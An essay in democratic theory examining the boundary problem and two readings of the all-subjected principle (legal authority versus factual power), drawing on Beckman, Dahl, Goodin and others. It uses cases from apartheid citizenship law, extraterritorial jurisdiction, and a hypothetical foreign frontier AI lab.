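# Subject to Authority or Subject to Power: Two Readings of Democratic Inclusion and the Case of Foreign AI Risk

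## The boundary problem and two meanings of "subject"

In democratic theory, the boundary problem is the question of who should be entitled to take part in which democratic decision. It arises because every vote presupposes a list of voters. Majority rule can settle a dispute within a group, but it can't determine who belongs to the group. Theorists call this group the demos, after the Greek word for "the people".

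The boundary problem arises in practice. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, gives the example of the Good Friday Agreement on Northern Ireland. Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland held referendums on it, while the people of Great Britain had no vote and were represented only by their government. An old-style Unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have called either of those gerrymandering, though both could be sincere democrats. In Stockholm, city residents voted in a referendum on congestion charges, but suburban commuters, who would also pay, did not.

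A vote cannot settle who may vote, because someone would first have to decide who takes part in that vote, and so on without end. Frederick Whelan, whose 1983 paper gave the problem its name, concluded that democratic theory cannot solve it from within, and the political scientist Robert Dahl largely agreed. Arrhenius thinks they are too pessimistic. An argument might still settle the question even though a vote cannot, and most of the literature since has looked for a principle that would settle it.

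Equal treatment in voting applies within a group that has already been defined on other grounds, so the long fight over the suffrage does not settle who should belong to that group. As Beckman (2023) points out in *The Boundaries of Democracy*, the rule that men and women must have the vote on equal terms has never meant that all men and women everywhere may vote in any country's elections.

### Why citizenship law cannot settle it

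In nearly every state, the right to vote depends on citizenship. New Zealand, where a year's residence is enough, is a rare exception. But citizenship is a legal status, and governments write the law that confers it. If democracy required only that citizens have the vote, a government could choose its own voters by choosing its citizens, and nobody could object on democratic grounds.

Apartheid South Africa tried something very similar. The black majority had no vote for the central parliament. Instead, the government gave black people political rights in "homelands" that were to cover about 13 percent of the country. The Republic of South Africa's *Bantu Homelands Citizenship Act, 1970* (1970) made every black person in the country a citizen of one homeland or another. Citizenship could be based on birth or domicile in the homeland, but also on speaking its population's language or having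 a "cultural or racial background" that tied the person to that population.

Beckman writes that under this law no black person was a citizen of South Africa. That overstates what the Act did in 1970, since section 2(4) left each homeland citizen "for all purposes a citizen of the Republic". Dugard (1980), in *South Africa's "Independent" Homelands*, traces the later loss of citizenship to the statutes by which Parliament declared Transkei (1976), Bophuthatswana (1977) and Venda (1979) independent. Section 6 of each statute made everyone with a listed connection to the territory a citizen of it and ended their South African citizenship. Ciskei followed on December 4, 1981, and in a 1987 judgment South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal confirmed that the people concerned had become aliens on that date by operation of law. A person living in Johannesburg could become a foreigner there without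 ever having been to the new state.

Before 1976, South Africa failed the citizenship test for who should vote, because millions of its own citizens had no vote for its parliament. The government could avoid that failure by stripping them of citizenship. C.P. Mulder, the minister in charge of the policy, told Parliament in February 1978 that at its logical conclusion "there will be not one black man with South African citizenship", and that Parliament would then have no moral obligation to accommodate black people politically. They would have gone on living and working in the same places under the same parliament's laws, yet under the citizenship test, denying them the vote would no longer have been wrong.

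One can try to rescue the test by asking who ought to be a citizen, as the political theorist Rainer Bauböck does. He argues that people have a claim to membership in a polity when their autonomy and well-being depend on it. By that standard, what South Africa did was clearly wrong. Beckman replies that this mixes two kinds of reason. A state may have reasons to be cautious in granting citizenship, such as keeping the political community stable, that have no bearing on whether a resident should have a say in the rules. Whoever is right, Bauböck's standard comes from outside citizenship law, as must any standard used to judge that law.

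### Affected or subjected

*Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius, 2024) names two classic answers to the boundary problem. According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it; according to the all-subjected principle, everyone subjected to the decision should. A say can be a vote or a weaker entitlement to take part, such as a formal right to contest the decision.

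*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray 2024) traces the all-affected idea to a maxim in Justinian's law code, that what touches all must have the approval of all. Dahl put forward a modern version in 1970 and saw almost at once that it could give foreigners a claim to vote. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should be allowed to vote in United States elections because those elections mattered so much to them. Robert Goodin has since embraced the conclusion that, in principle, virtually everyone should have a vote on virtually everything. Many other theorists regard that conclusion as a reason to look for a different principle.

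The main attraction of the all-subjected principle, as Andrić (2020) explains in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, is its link with self-government. If democracy means that people govern themselves, then those who are governed should be among those who govern. The US Congress can ruin a foreign exporter with a tariff, but on the usual understanding it has not governed that exporter, so the principle would not give the exporter a say.

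On Beckman's account, finding that someone is a subject creates a strong presumption in favor of including that person. Weighty reasons can defeat the presumption, and it applies only where the body in question ought to be democratic at all. Beckman also reads the principle as covering all subjects and only subjects. Each additional voter dilutes the influence of the rest, so non-subjects should presumptively be excluded. The people who decide may still have to respect non-subjects' interests. For example, someone who lives downstream of a dam can have a claim not to be drowned by it without having a claim to vote on it.

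### What Dahl meant by "subject"

The principle depends on what "subject" means, but Dahl, the theorist most closely associated with it, used the word loosely. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he held that "every adult subject to a government and its laws" has an unqualified right to belong to the demos, a sentence Andrić quotes as the classic formulation. Beckman found that the notion shifts over the course of the book. On page 96, people are subject to laws when they are "compelled to obey" them, but Dahl refers instead to the state's authority on page 98 and to binding collective decisions on page 120. In *On Democracy*, Dahl (2015) refers to adults who reside permanently in a country and are "subject to its laws", which excludes tourists but does not clarify what "subject" means.

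These descriptions do not all apply to the same people. A robber with a gun compels a victim to hand over a wallet, but the robber has made no rule, and nobody thinks the victim is under the robber's authority. A chess federation makes decisions that bind its members and expects them to comply, though it can do little to a player who walks away. Compulsion concerns what will happen to people who refuse, whereas a decision that is binding, or is claimed to be, concerns what they are supposed to do. Authority concerns the standing of whoever makes the decision.

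Later writers have drawn on different parts of Dahl's wording. In the formulations Andrić collects, Claudio López-Guerra speaks of people who live permanently under a polity's laws and binding decisions, David Miller of people whom its decisions will coerce, and Arash Abizadeh of "those subjected to the exercise of political power". Andrić sorts the field into views that treat a subject as someone the law binds and views that treat a subject as someone exposed to the state's coercion.

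This report distinguishes two broad readings of "subject." On the *legal-authority reading*, a person is subject to a body that claims the right to be obeyed and addresses its rules to them. Beckman's theory, which makes the claim to authority decisive, is the most developed version. On the *factual-power reading*, a person is subject to any agent that has effective power over them, whether or not it claims obedience. Coercion is the most familiar form of such power, though perhaps not the only one.

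### Two kinds of power

The two readings rest on a distinction between two things people call power. Normative power is the ability to change what others ought to do or may do. A homeowner uses it by inviting a neighbor in, which makes it permissible to enter a house where entry would otherwise be trespassing. Causal power is the ability to change what happens to people. The homeowner uses it by locking the door, which physically keeps the neighbor out.

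States have both normative and causal power. Suppose a parliament raises the income tax. On the day the law takes effect, every taxpayer has a new legal duty to pay more, including those who have not heard about it. The state has exercised normative power, or at least claims to have done so, since a philosopher may doubt whether a statute can create a duty to obey. When some taxpayers then fail to pay, officials exercise causal power by taking the money out of their bank accounts. The same institutions hold both powers over the same population, and either power alone would seem to justify the right to vote, so citizens living in their own country rarely have reason to ask which one is its ground.

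This probably explains how Dahl could move between compulsion and authority without trouble. Later writers still do so. Fung and Gray introduce the all-subjected principle in terms of subjection to a government's authority, and in the next sentence tie citizens' influence to the government's "special power to make coercive decisions".

Across a border, a government can have one kind of power over people without the other. A government that lets factory smoke drift into a neighboring country changes the air people there breathe without demanding anything of them. It can also claim the obedience of people overseas by passing a law addressed to them, even when it can do nothing to them. Anyone who applies the all-subjected principle to foreigners has to decide which of these, if either, counts as subjection.

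### A laboratory in one country, a bystander in another

Fung and Gray open with a case from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*. A billionaire in Texas decides to cool the planet by firing sulfur into the upper atmosphere from an enormous gun. Some regions get a milder climate and others get worse storms. Texas authorities do not care, and Washington hardly notices. Foreign governments, which have no recognized way to object, send spies and in one case soldiers. As Fung and Gray say, the all-affected principle would give everyone in the world a say in the project. The all-subjected principle is harder to apply because the billionaire has given no orders to anyone abroad.

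The discussion below uses a hypothetical case with the same structure. A laboratory in country A lawfully trains a frontier AI model, one of the most capable in existence at the time. A's legislature has decided which tests and safeguards to require, and the laboratory complies. There is still some chance of a catastrophe that would spread beyond A's borders. For example, someone might use the model to start an epidemic, or its developers might lose control of it. The size of the chance does not matter for now, as long as it is real.

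Mara lives in country B. She is not a citizen of A and has never lived or voted there, but she bears part of the risk, so she may be called an exposed foreigner. Nobody in A tells her to do anything, and no official threatens her. The safety rules are addressed to the laboratory, and the laboratory instructs its own staff. If the catastrophe never comes, she may never learn that there was a risk.

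The laboratory's decision to train the model and the decision of A's government to allow it on those terms almost certainly affect Mara's interests, but it is much less clear whether they subject her to anything. On the legal-authority reading, the question is whether any body that claims a right to be obeyed has addressed a rule to her, given that the rules governing the project are addressed to other people. On the factual-power reading, the question is whether being able to expose her to catastrophe, without ordering or threatening her, gives someone effective power over her or only means that their decision affects her. If she is under someone's power, is it the laboratory's or that of the government that could have stopped it?

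## How a claim to be obeyed makes someone a subject

A stranger on a train can order the other passengers to stand up, but that does not make them the stranger's subjects. To explain what more it takes on the legal-authority reading, Beckman draws on two legal philosophers, H.L.A. Hart and Joseph Raz. Hart explained where a power to decide for others comes from, and Raz explained what people claim when they use it.

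### Rules that give someone the power to decide

In *The Concept of Law*, Hart described a legal system as a union of two kinds of rules. Primary rules tell people how to behave, for example by requiring them to pay a tax. Secondary rules are rules about rules, such as the parts of a constitution that empower a parliament to legislate.

Beckman finds the same structure in any association that has bylaws. The president of a chess club can set the date of a tournament because the club's rules give the president that power. Another member cannot set the date, even if that member is more popular and more competent. Beckman calls such a body of rules a "normative system", and it need not be in writing. Friends create one when they agree on how to make certain decisions and agree to abide by the results. As Cass notes in *Subjection and inclusion* (2023), a review essay on Beckman's book, this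 definition requires less than Hart's did. Hart's legal system also needs rules for changing the law and settling disputes about it, whereas Beckman seems to require only rules that purport to confer authority.

The theory therefore covers clubs and companies as well as states. Dahl thought democratic standards apply to all associations, but his definition of a subject covered only governments. Beckman wants a definition that works for every association.

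### Reasons that set other reasons aside

On Raz's account, a body that makes a binding decision tries to give people an *exclusionary reason*, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. People weigh ordinary reasons against each other, such as the fun of a friend's party against the walk there on a rainy night. In Cass's example of a speed limit, being late for work is a reason to drive faster, but the law purports to rule that reason out, however strong it is. A driver who takes the limit as binding no longer treats lateness as a possible justification for speeding.

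Beckman explains how a decision could have this effect by starting with the decisions people make for themselves. Deciding means weighing the considerations and settling on a conclusion. Someone who says they have decided to take a job, but that the decision gives them no reason to take it, has not really decided. A body with authority claims to settle matters in this way for other people.

It also claims that its decisions bind whatever they are, which philosophers call content-independence. If parliament sets the speed limit at 80, drivers ought to keep to 80, and if it had chosen 90, they ought to have kept to 90. Beckman compares a colleague who advises someone to give a lecture next week with an employer who decides that they will. The colleague's advice is worth following only if it is good, whereas the employer means to settle the question even if the employee thinks another week would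 be better.

### Claiming authority and being believed

Only a body with legitimate authority really has the moral right to bind people in this way. For Raz, authority over a person is legitimate when following its directives helps that person act on reasons they already have. A food-safety agency might qualify because it knows far more about toxins than shoppers do. Beckman doubts that many legal systems, if any, would pass this test as a whole.

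But a body can claim a right it lacks. According to Raz, every legal system claims legitimate authority, whereas a robber does not. Some critics object that a legal system is too abstract to claim anything. Beckman is content to say that lawmakers or officials make the claim, as long as someone does.

Claiming authority is not enough to make someone a subject, or the stranger on the train could acquire subjects just by claiming it. Raz wrote that a *de facto authority* either claims legitimacy or is believed to have it. Beckman argues that it takes both. Suppose a customer asks a shopkeeper why the shop is closed on Sundays, and the shopkeeper, mistaking the customer for an official, promises to open. The shopkeeper believes in an authority that nobody has claimed, since the customer never meant to tell anyone what to do. Conversely, if an employer claims the right to run a workplace but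 no employee recognizes that right, the claim regulates nothing.

Beckman is less exact about how many people have to believe. He requires "at least some" of the subjects in an association to do so, and a significant part of the population in a state. Most citizens know little about what makes a law valid. Hart thought that officials could sustain a legal system on their own, though he called a society where the public merely followed along "deplorably sheep-like". Beckman expects more of the public than Hart does, but not legal expertise. People can rely on rough signs that a measure is law, such as its passage through the constitutional procedure, and then use the measure to judge their own conduct and other people's.

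Even so, using a rule as a standard is different from believing that its maker is legitimate. A chess player may find the rule on capturing *en passant* annoying and still hold opponents to it. Beckman therefore weakens the condition, so that a state qualifies if people widely believe that its authority is *not illegitimate*. Ordinary states can meet this weaker condition more easily, but it makes authority harder to distinguish from fear. Most people in a well-run state and most people in a police state may say nothing against the government's right to rule, so the theory depends on the two groups having different reasons for keeping quiet.

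Put together, these parts give the following definition.

> A person P is a subject of a body B when:
> 1. rules give B the power to make decisions of the relevant kind;
> 2. B claims legitimate authority, meaning a moral right to give people exclusionary and content-independent reasons for action;
> 3. enough people accept that claim, or at least do not reject it; and
> 4. B addresses the claim to P.

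Conditions 1 to 3 make B a de facto authority, and condition 4 makes P one of its subjects. If B ought to be democratic, P then has a presumptive claim to a say. For states, Beckman also limits how far such a claim can extend across borders.

Under this definition, someone can be a subject without being a member or citizen. Beckman describes a housing association that admits only owners as members but makes rules for everyone in the building. The tenants are also subjects, so to be democratic, the association should give them a say alongside the owners. Poscharsky (2024), reviewing the book, draws the same conclusion about a Romanian citizen who lives permanently in Germany. German law requires her to obey, as it does her neighbors, but she cannot vote in federal or state elections.

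### Why the decision need not be morally binding

On a simpler theory, people are subject to a decision when they have a moral duty to obey it. Beckman calls this the moralized version of the principle. The duty might come from consent, as when someone freely joins a club and accepts its rules, or from the value of the bonds among members. Poscharsky notes that other surveys of the all-subjected principle do not list this version. But it is a natural way to understand the word "binding", and Beckman develops the authority account largely by contrast with it.

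The moralized version fails when decisions are unjust. If nobody has a moral duty to obey an unjust law, as seems plausible, then nobody is subject to it, and nobody can demand a say in it on that ground. Black South Africans had no moral duty to obey the laws of apartheid, so on the moralized version they were not subject to those laws and had no claim to vote on them. Beckman objects that people would lose their claim to take part when they need it most. People have often demanded the vote because they were suffering an injustice and hoped to end it.

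The moralized version might also apply to nobody. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued that perhaps every claim to authority is mistaken. If so, no one has ever been a subject in the moralized sense, and no one has ever had a claim to a say. A defender might answer that democratic procedures make laws morally binding. But then people would become subjects only once their state was democratic, and the principle could not determine whom an undemocratic state should include.

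Beckman avoids these problems by looking at the claim to authority and setting aside whether it is true. The South African government told black people that they ought to obey its laws. On this approach, that demand could make them subjects even if they had every right to ignore it, provided the government had enough acceptance to count as a de facto authority.

### People who refuse to obey

Beckman argues that people can be subject to an authority they reject, even if an authority exists only where enough people accept it. He distinguishes what makes an authority exist from what makes a particular person subject to it. Once enough people accept an authority, it can address its rules to everyone, including dissidents, who therefore do not lose their claim to a say by dissenting.

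Social norms work in a similar way. In some countries, visitors take off their shoes before entering a home. This is a norm only because enough people follow it, but a visitor who keeps their shoes on still breaks it. People can also refuse only what has been demanded of them. A tax resister and a foreigner who has never heard of the tax both fail to pay, but only the resister is refusing.

Whether someone is a subject depends on what other people think of the authority, not on that person's own opinion of it. Beckman imagines a minority that gets its candidates onto the board of an association by breaking the bylaws. If most members deplore this but still accept the association's right to decide, it keeps its authority over all of them, including those who regard the new board as illegitimate. If enough members conclude that the association no longer has that right, it loses its authority,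 and the members lose their ground for claiming a say.

This is a minor problem in a stamp club, where members can stop coming. But a government with an army can go on ruling after its people have stopped believing in its right to rule. Whether they are still subjects then depends on whether force can make someone a subject, and Beckman denies that it can.

### Stamp collectors, terrorists and the weather

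Beckman compares two decisions. A group of terrorists announces that it will set off a bomb at an unknown location unless the authorities meet its demands. A local stamp collectors' club decides that its members should meet only on Tuesdays. The terrorists' decision matters far more, and it gives the authorities reason to evacuate buildings and everyone else reason to take care. But these are prudential reasons, which come from the decision's consequences, like the reason to leave a building with a gas leak. The club's decision is trivial, yet the club is telling its members what they *ought* to do and expects them to comply because it has so decided.

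Beckman then changes the example so that local thugs force the club's chairman to hold the meetings on Tuesdays. The practical difference is small, since a member who wants to see the others still has reason to come on Tuesdays. But the club itself has not made a decision, so the member has no rule to comply with.

Beckman compares punishment by the state to bad weather. Torrential rain and ice storms often stop people from doing what they would otherwise have done, but they don't impose a duty on anyone. A fine or a prison sentence, considered only as something unpleasant to avoid, likewise gives people a reason to act differently but not a duty to obey. This argument draws on Hart's criticism of John Austin, a nineteenth-century jurist who analyzed laws as commands that a sovereign backs with threats. Hart objected that, on Austin's account, saying the law binds someone could mean only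 that the person risks suffering for breaking it.

Threatening people is different from claiming authority over them, but this does not show that only a claim to authority can entitle people to a say. The comparison with the weather is especially weak because nobody decides that it will rain. Penalties are chosen by someone, and the people who may suffer them could sensibly ask for a voice in that choice. The terrorists also make a decision, and it would be absurd to give their victims a vote on where to put the bomb, but that may only be because the terrorists have no right to decide it at all.

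Poscharsky makes the related complaint that Beckman seems to argue against the view that coercion makes people subjects, but really relies on the premise that democracy concerns only systems of norms. Beckman does say that the book aims to clarify the all-subjected principle, not to defend it against its rivals. But this doesn't answer Poscharsky's further point that even someone who accepts Beckman's idea of democracy could hold that coercion is a second ground for inclusion.

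Poscharsky agrees with Beckman that authority is a sufficient ground for inclusion. FIFA, the governing body of world football, can impose sanctions on people but has no police to enforce them. Critics can still complain that it is undemocratic, and that complaint would make no sense if only coercion counted. Poscharsky thinks Beckman has not shown that authority is also a necessary ground, and that seems right.

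### Decisions that regulate nobody else

If authority is necessary, as Beckman holds, the all-subjected principle does not apply to a large class of decisions. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known example, in which four men propose to the same woman. Her choice will affect each of them deeply, perhaps for life, so the all-affected principle seems to give all four a say in whom she marries. Nozick thought this absurd and concluded that the principle was wrong.

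Defenders of the all-affected principle have tried to exclude such cases. Laura Valentini, for example, sets aside interests that fall within the personal freedoms that a constitution ought to protect. Beckman objects that the choice of where to draw the line between private and public matters itself affects everyone. Under the all-affected principle, everyone should then help draw the line, so nobody can fix it in advance to exclude the suitors.

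Beckman's own explanation is that the woman does not tell the suitors to do anything, and her decision gives no one but herself a reason to act. If one of the men announced that he had decided she would marry him, he would have no authority over her either, because she does not recognize him as having any. The five could, however, agree to settle the matter by a collective decision. This would create a small normative system, and if its decisions ought to be democratic, all five should have a say. A state that regulates marriage, for instance by forbidding polygamy, also has subjects in this area, because it addresses rules to people.

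Beckman counts a decision as private if it does not claim authority over anyone else's conduct, regardless of how much harm it may do or how many people it may affect. Private decisions therefore include much more than personal matters such as love and haircuts. The Texas billionaire who fires sulfur into the sky makes a private decision, as long as he gives no one orders, and so perhaps does a laboratory that trains a dangerous model.

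The definition may also let in too many people. When a homeowner forbids guests to smoke, property law gives the owner the power to make that rule, the owner claims a right to have guests obey it, and most guests accept that right. By the definition above, the guests seem to be subjects. Beckman can reply that the principle applies only to bodies that ought to be democratic, and few people think house rules for guests should be put to a vote. That reply is fair, but it depends heavily on a condition that the book leaves largely unexplained. Poscharsky complains that Beckman offers no criteria for identifying collective decisions that need not be democratic, nor even an example of one.

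Beckman also excludes the influence of social norms and of experts. Nobody decided that it is rude to push ahead in a queue, so there was no procedure to leave anyone out of. Experts do reach decisions, but as experts they tell people what to believe rather than what to do. A scientific council that reports which measures worked against COVID-19 therefore has no subjects, while a public health department with the power to order people to take those measures does have them.

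### Rule by terror

A far more troubling case is a regime that controls every part of people's lives but has no authority over them in Beckman's sense. The book's example is the General Government, which Germany set up in the parts of Poland that neither it nor its allies annexed after the Polish surrender in 1939. Hans Frank, the governor general, ruled it by decree. The regime aimed to exterminate the people it considered undesirable and exploit the rest. It made little effort to govern by law or apply its own rules consistently.

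Beckman gives two reasons why this regime was not a de facto authority. First, few if any of the residents can have accepted its right to rule. Second, Beckman draws on the legal theorist Horacio Spector, who argues that officials can claim legitimate authority only if they can think of themselves as having moral authority, and that officials who pursue blatantly immoral policies cannot.

The reason based on belief is the stronger one, because fanatics can be sincere about their right to rule, and a regime that issues decrees does appear to be telling people what they ought to do. But Beckman needs only one of the two reasons. If the residents did not accept the regime's claim, they were not its subjects, and the all-subjected principle did not entitle them to a say in how the regime ruled them.

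Beckman calls the resulting criticism the "naked tyranny" objection and credits it to James Lindley Wilson's *Making the All‐Affected Principle Safe for Democracy* (2022). As Beckman presents it, the objection is that victims of tyranny are surely as entitled to democratic rule as anyone else, so a theory is mistaken if it denies them this because their rulers are too brutal to claim legitimacy.

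Beckman replies that the all-subjected principle is meant to settle who should take part in a body if that body ought to be democratic, not to explain what is wrong with tyranny. There are powerful reasons to replace a tyranny with a legal order and to make that order democratic, but they do not come from a theory of inclusion.

The reply answers part of the objection. We can condemn the General Government without a theory of voting rights, and once a lawful government had replaced it, the same residents would have been subjects with a claim to a say. But people living under tyranny often complain that their rulers gave them no part in decisions about their own lives. Beckman has to say that this complaint is mistaken, at least as a complaint about democratic inclusion.

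The reply also undercuts Beckman's case against the moralized version, which was that people lost their claim to a say where they needed it most. The residents of occupied Poland lose theirs on Beckman's version. If Beckman can answer that the case against tyranny rests on other grounds, a defender of the moralized version can say the same about the case against injustice. Beckman's version still has a real advantage, though only one of degree, because it leaves far fewer people without a claim. The moralized version excludes anyone who lives under an unjust law, even in an otherwise decent state, while Beckman's excludes only those whose rulers have lost, or never had, enough acceptance.

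Apartheid South Africa is an awkward case for Beckman's test. Its government had courts and statutes, and the white minority largely accepted its right to rule, but much of the black majority did not. Black South Africans were subjects if acceptance by some people is enough, but perhaps not if a state needs acceptance across the population. Spector's test raises the same doubt, since apartheid laws were blatantly immoral. A government could escape the citizenship test by changing people's legal status. It would be a poor result if it could also escape Beckman's test by becoming so brutal that nobody accepted its right to rule any longer.

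Poscharsky questions whether Beckman can separate the question of who should be included from the question of which decisions ought to be democratic, as the reply requires. Beckman says that a theory of inclusion does not answer the second question. Yet the book places private decisions outside democracy because they involve no claim to authority over others, and such a claim is also its test for who is a subject. If the test helps to settle where democracy is called for, Beckman cannot so easily dismiss the fact that it does not address tyranny.

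### Minor authorities and overlapping ones

Cass raises a different worry, about bodies that clearly have authority but only over minor matters. The International Chess Federation meets all of Beckman's conditions, but it regulates fairly trivial choices, and anyone can easily leave it or never join. Cass doubts that its members have even a presumptive claim to a say. The law of a state governs people's basic liberties and is very hard to escape, and Cass suggests that these features give its subjects their claim.

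Beckman holds that exclusion from a state harms people more than exclusion from a club, but that the conditions for inclusion are the same for both. This keeps the theory simple, but if Cass is right, authority is only part of what gives people a claim to a say. How deeply a body shapes people's lives and how hard it is for them to leave are facts about its power over them, so a theory that made the claim to a say depend on those facts would move some way toward the factual-power reading.

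Cass also questions Beckman's view that only one legal system can bind a person at a time. The argument is that an exclusionary reason shuts out competing claims, so two legal systems cannot both give one to the same person. Cass accepts this where both regulate the same conduct. If a resident's own state forbids theft, a foreign state cannot add a second exclusionary reason not to steal. But someone who lives under a state's law can also be under the authority of the chess federation and the scout club, because all three regulate different choices. Cass argues that a foreign state could likewise have authority over an outsider on a matter that the outsider's own state does not regulate.

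## How far a state's law reaches people abroad

International law lets a state make laws for people abroad. In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people on the Turkish ship. Turkey put the French officer of the watch on trial, and France protested that a Turkish court had no right to judge him. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Turkey in 1927. Beckman explains that the judgment leaves states free to legislate about conduct abroad unless some rule of international law forbids it. But a state may not send its police into another state to enforce such laws without that state's consent.

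On the legal-authority reading, foreigners are subjects of a state only if it addresses its rules to them. Theorists have tried to determine whether it does from the wording of the law, the state's power to punish, and what its courts and agencies can establish.

### The wording of the law

The wording of a typical law against murder does not limit the ban to killings in that country. If the wording decides whom a law covers, this law covers everyone, wherever they are. Robert Goodin drew this conclusion in a 2016 article, which Beckman quotes: "everyone everywhere in the world is strictly subject to those laws".

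Goodin's best evidence is universal jurisdiction, the right that states claim to try certain crimes no matter who committed them or where. Every state reportedly claims it over piracy, and many also claim it over genocide, torture and war crimes. Goodin argued that a state with such laws owes a vote on them to all the foreigners they cover. These foreigners are subject to the laws even though hardly any of them will ever be prosecuted, just as citizens are subject to the law against murder even though most will never be prosecuted for it.

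States have long claimed the right to prosecute anyone, anywhere in the world, who counterfeits their currency, and many now claim the same right over people who plan or assist terrorism. Goodin concludes that a great many foreigners should have a vote, at least on those laws. He repeated the argument in a chapter of a book edited by Fung and Gray (2024), in the part titled *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*.

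This is awkward for people who chose the all-subjected principle because it seemed to keep the electorate close to its present size. Andrić accepts Goodin's verdict about universal jurisdiction but does not think it counts against the principle. A state that governs people abroad without giving them a say does conflict with the ideal of self-government, but it can avoid the conflict by not making such laws. It could not avoid the conflict under the all-affected principle, because almost any law it passes, or fails to pass, will affect people everywhere. Andrić adds that universal jurisdiction may still be justified despite being somewhat undemocratic. That seems sensible for genocide, since few people would want to delay punishing it until everyone subject to the law had a vote.

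Beckman replies that universal jurisdiction has limits. States may claim it over piracy only in international waters. Swedish law forbids sex with a child anywhere in the world, but Sweden prosecutes only suspects who are present in the country. These limits shorten Goodin's list but don't remove the problem. No such limit applies to genocide, and Sweden's condition restricts only whom it prosecutes, so the prohibition still applies to everyone.

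### Rewards for obeying foreign law

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh objected in 2021 that it is absurd to think a state's law against murder applies to everyone in the world. Suppose the government rewarded people for complying with the law. If the law applied to everyone, nearly everyone alive would be complying, and the government would have to reward billions of people who had never heard of the law. Abizadeh uses the hypothetical reward to bring out whom we think the law covers, not to suggest that any government might offer one.

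Beckman answers that legal systems hardly ever reward compliance, and that if one did, we might accept that everyone should be rewarded. The first answer misses the point of a thought experiment. The second is fair but will not persuade anyone who shares Abizadeh's reaction. A better reply is that rewarding Swedes for obeying Sweden's law against murder would be odd too. Most of them, like a fisherman in Peru, would not kill anyone even without that law, so the oddity may come from rewarding people for what they would have done anyway.

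Abizadeh's test works better on laws that apply only within a territory. A Swedish speed limit can be read in two ways:

- **Narrow scope:** if you are in Sweden, you are required to keep to the limit.
- **Wide scope:** everyone is required to keep to the limit if they are in Sweden.

On the narrow reading, the fisherman has no duty under the law. On the wide reading, he has a duty that he fulfills by staying in Peru, and everyone in the world is subject to every country's parking rules. It would indeed be silly to reward him for keeping to the Swedish speed limit. Abizadeh prefers the narrow reading, partly to protect his own argument that foreigners should have a say in border controls. Inoue (2024), in *The Proper Scope of the All-Subjected Principle*, thinks the narrow reading is not a plausible way to avoid this problem, and proposes that a person can qualify for a vote under either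 the narrow reading or a restricted version of the wide one.

The choice of reading does not help with universal jurisdiction, whoever is right about speed limits. A law against genocide committed anywhere has no "if you are in Sweden" condition to interpret, so it applies to the fisherman on both readings.

### The power to punish

Goodin once held, in *Democratically Binding* (2011), that a law binds people only if it is addressed to them and has some backing, usually partly physical and partly moral. Without that backing, the law would leave people's options unchanged and be "an empty formality". By that standard, many universal-jurisdiction laws do not fully bind the fisherman.

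On the enforcement account, a state's law reaches as far as its power to impose sanctions. Beckman traces this account to Thomas Hobbes, who thought that agreements not backed by force were only words, and to the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen. For Kelsen, laws are primarily instructions to officials about when to use force, and the law affects ordinary people through what those officials may do to them.

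Since a state's police normally can't act beyond its border, that power depends on what foreigners have that the state can seize or cancel, such as a bank account, a visa or a business. The United States can therefore enforce its law against a multinational bank but not against the fisherman, even if the same statute covers both. A foreigner could become a subject by opening a bank account there and stop being one by closing it.

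Beckman objects that this account confuses what a legal system needs in order to exist with whom its rules cover. A legal system may need to be able to use force, but that doesn't mean each of its rules covers only the people it can punish. The state still tells people to pay tax on income they have hidden so well that the tax office will never find it. This is a good objection if the question is whom the state addresses, but it is weaker against someone who thinks exposure to punishment is what gives people a claim to a say, which is a version of the factual-power reading.

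### What courts and agencies can establish

On Beckman's own account, people are subject to a law only if institutions can determine that it applies to them. The account starts from laws that nobody applies, such as old statutes that remain on the books although every court and agency ignores them. A historian could reconstruct the law of the Roman Empire in detail, but nobody is subject to it today because no institution is left to determine what it requires of anyone.

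Second, on this account, a legal system claims to be the only final legal authority in its domain. It can let in rules from elsewhere, as when one country recognizes marriages from another, but it decides which ones. For example, foreign marriages involving minors had been valid in the Netherlands only because Dutch law allowed them to be, and the country stopped recognizing them under a 2015 law.

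Together, these two conditions limit a state's authority to its territory. A foreign court can decide that its law covers a person in the Netherlands, but the Dutch legal system can refuse to recognize the decision. The foreign claim is then valid by the foreign system's standards but not exclusive where the person lives. Beckman concludes that no state can make anyone outside its territory a subject.

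Beckman treats this limit as a fact about the present world that could change. Britain once ran a Supreme Court for China in Shanghai, which had jurisdiction over British nationals in China under treaties that Western powers had imposed. If states could again establish their authority abroad, more people would be entitled to vote.

Beckman says that an American who lives in the United States and owns a house in New Zealand is not subject to New Zealand's tax on the house, and merely has an incentive to pay it. Yet New Zealand's authorities can work out what the owner owes, and their claim on the house has no obvious rival. Only the owner's presence in the country is missing. This makes presence inside the border look like a separate condition, although Beckman's argument was supposed to derive it from what institutions can do.

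### Living under two legal systems

Beckman thinks only one legal system can bind a person at a time, because an exclusionary reason rules out rival ones. If every state's law against murder covered everyone, each of us would be under nearly two hundred authorities, each claiming to exclude the others. The problem is easier to see when laws conflict, as they do on abortion, but Beckman thinks it remains even when all the laws agree.

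Federal states are a problem for this view. Alabama and the United States both prohibit people with certain criminal convictions from having a gun. In *Gamble v. United States* (2019), the US Supreme Court confirmed that both governments may prosecute someone for the same act of possession, because each is enforcing its own law. People in Alabama are subject to both governments and elect both legislatures.

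Beckman can answer that this is one system with two levels, since he allows a national legal system to admit rules made by lower ones. But then two lawmakers with different electorates can still address the same person about the same act. And if a constitution can admit Alabama's law, it can also admit a foreign state's. Beckman accepts that people can be bound by foreign rules that their own state recognizes, so foreign authority stops at the border only when the host state refuses to recognize it.

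Dual nationals raise a similar difficulty. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so both governments can demand tax on the same salary from an American-Swedish citizen living in Stockholm. On Beckman's account, only the Swedish demand makes this person a subject. But someone can pay both, and tax credits make that easier. Since Beckman would presumptively exclude non-subjects, Americans who live permanently abroad would also lose their claim to vote in American elections, at least on this ground. Some theorists, including Claudio López-Guerra, welcome that result for long-term expatriates, but it is a large change to base on the idea that only one system can bind a person.

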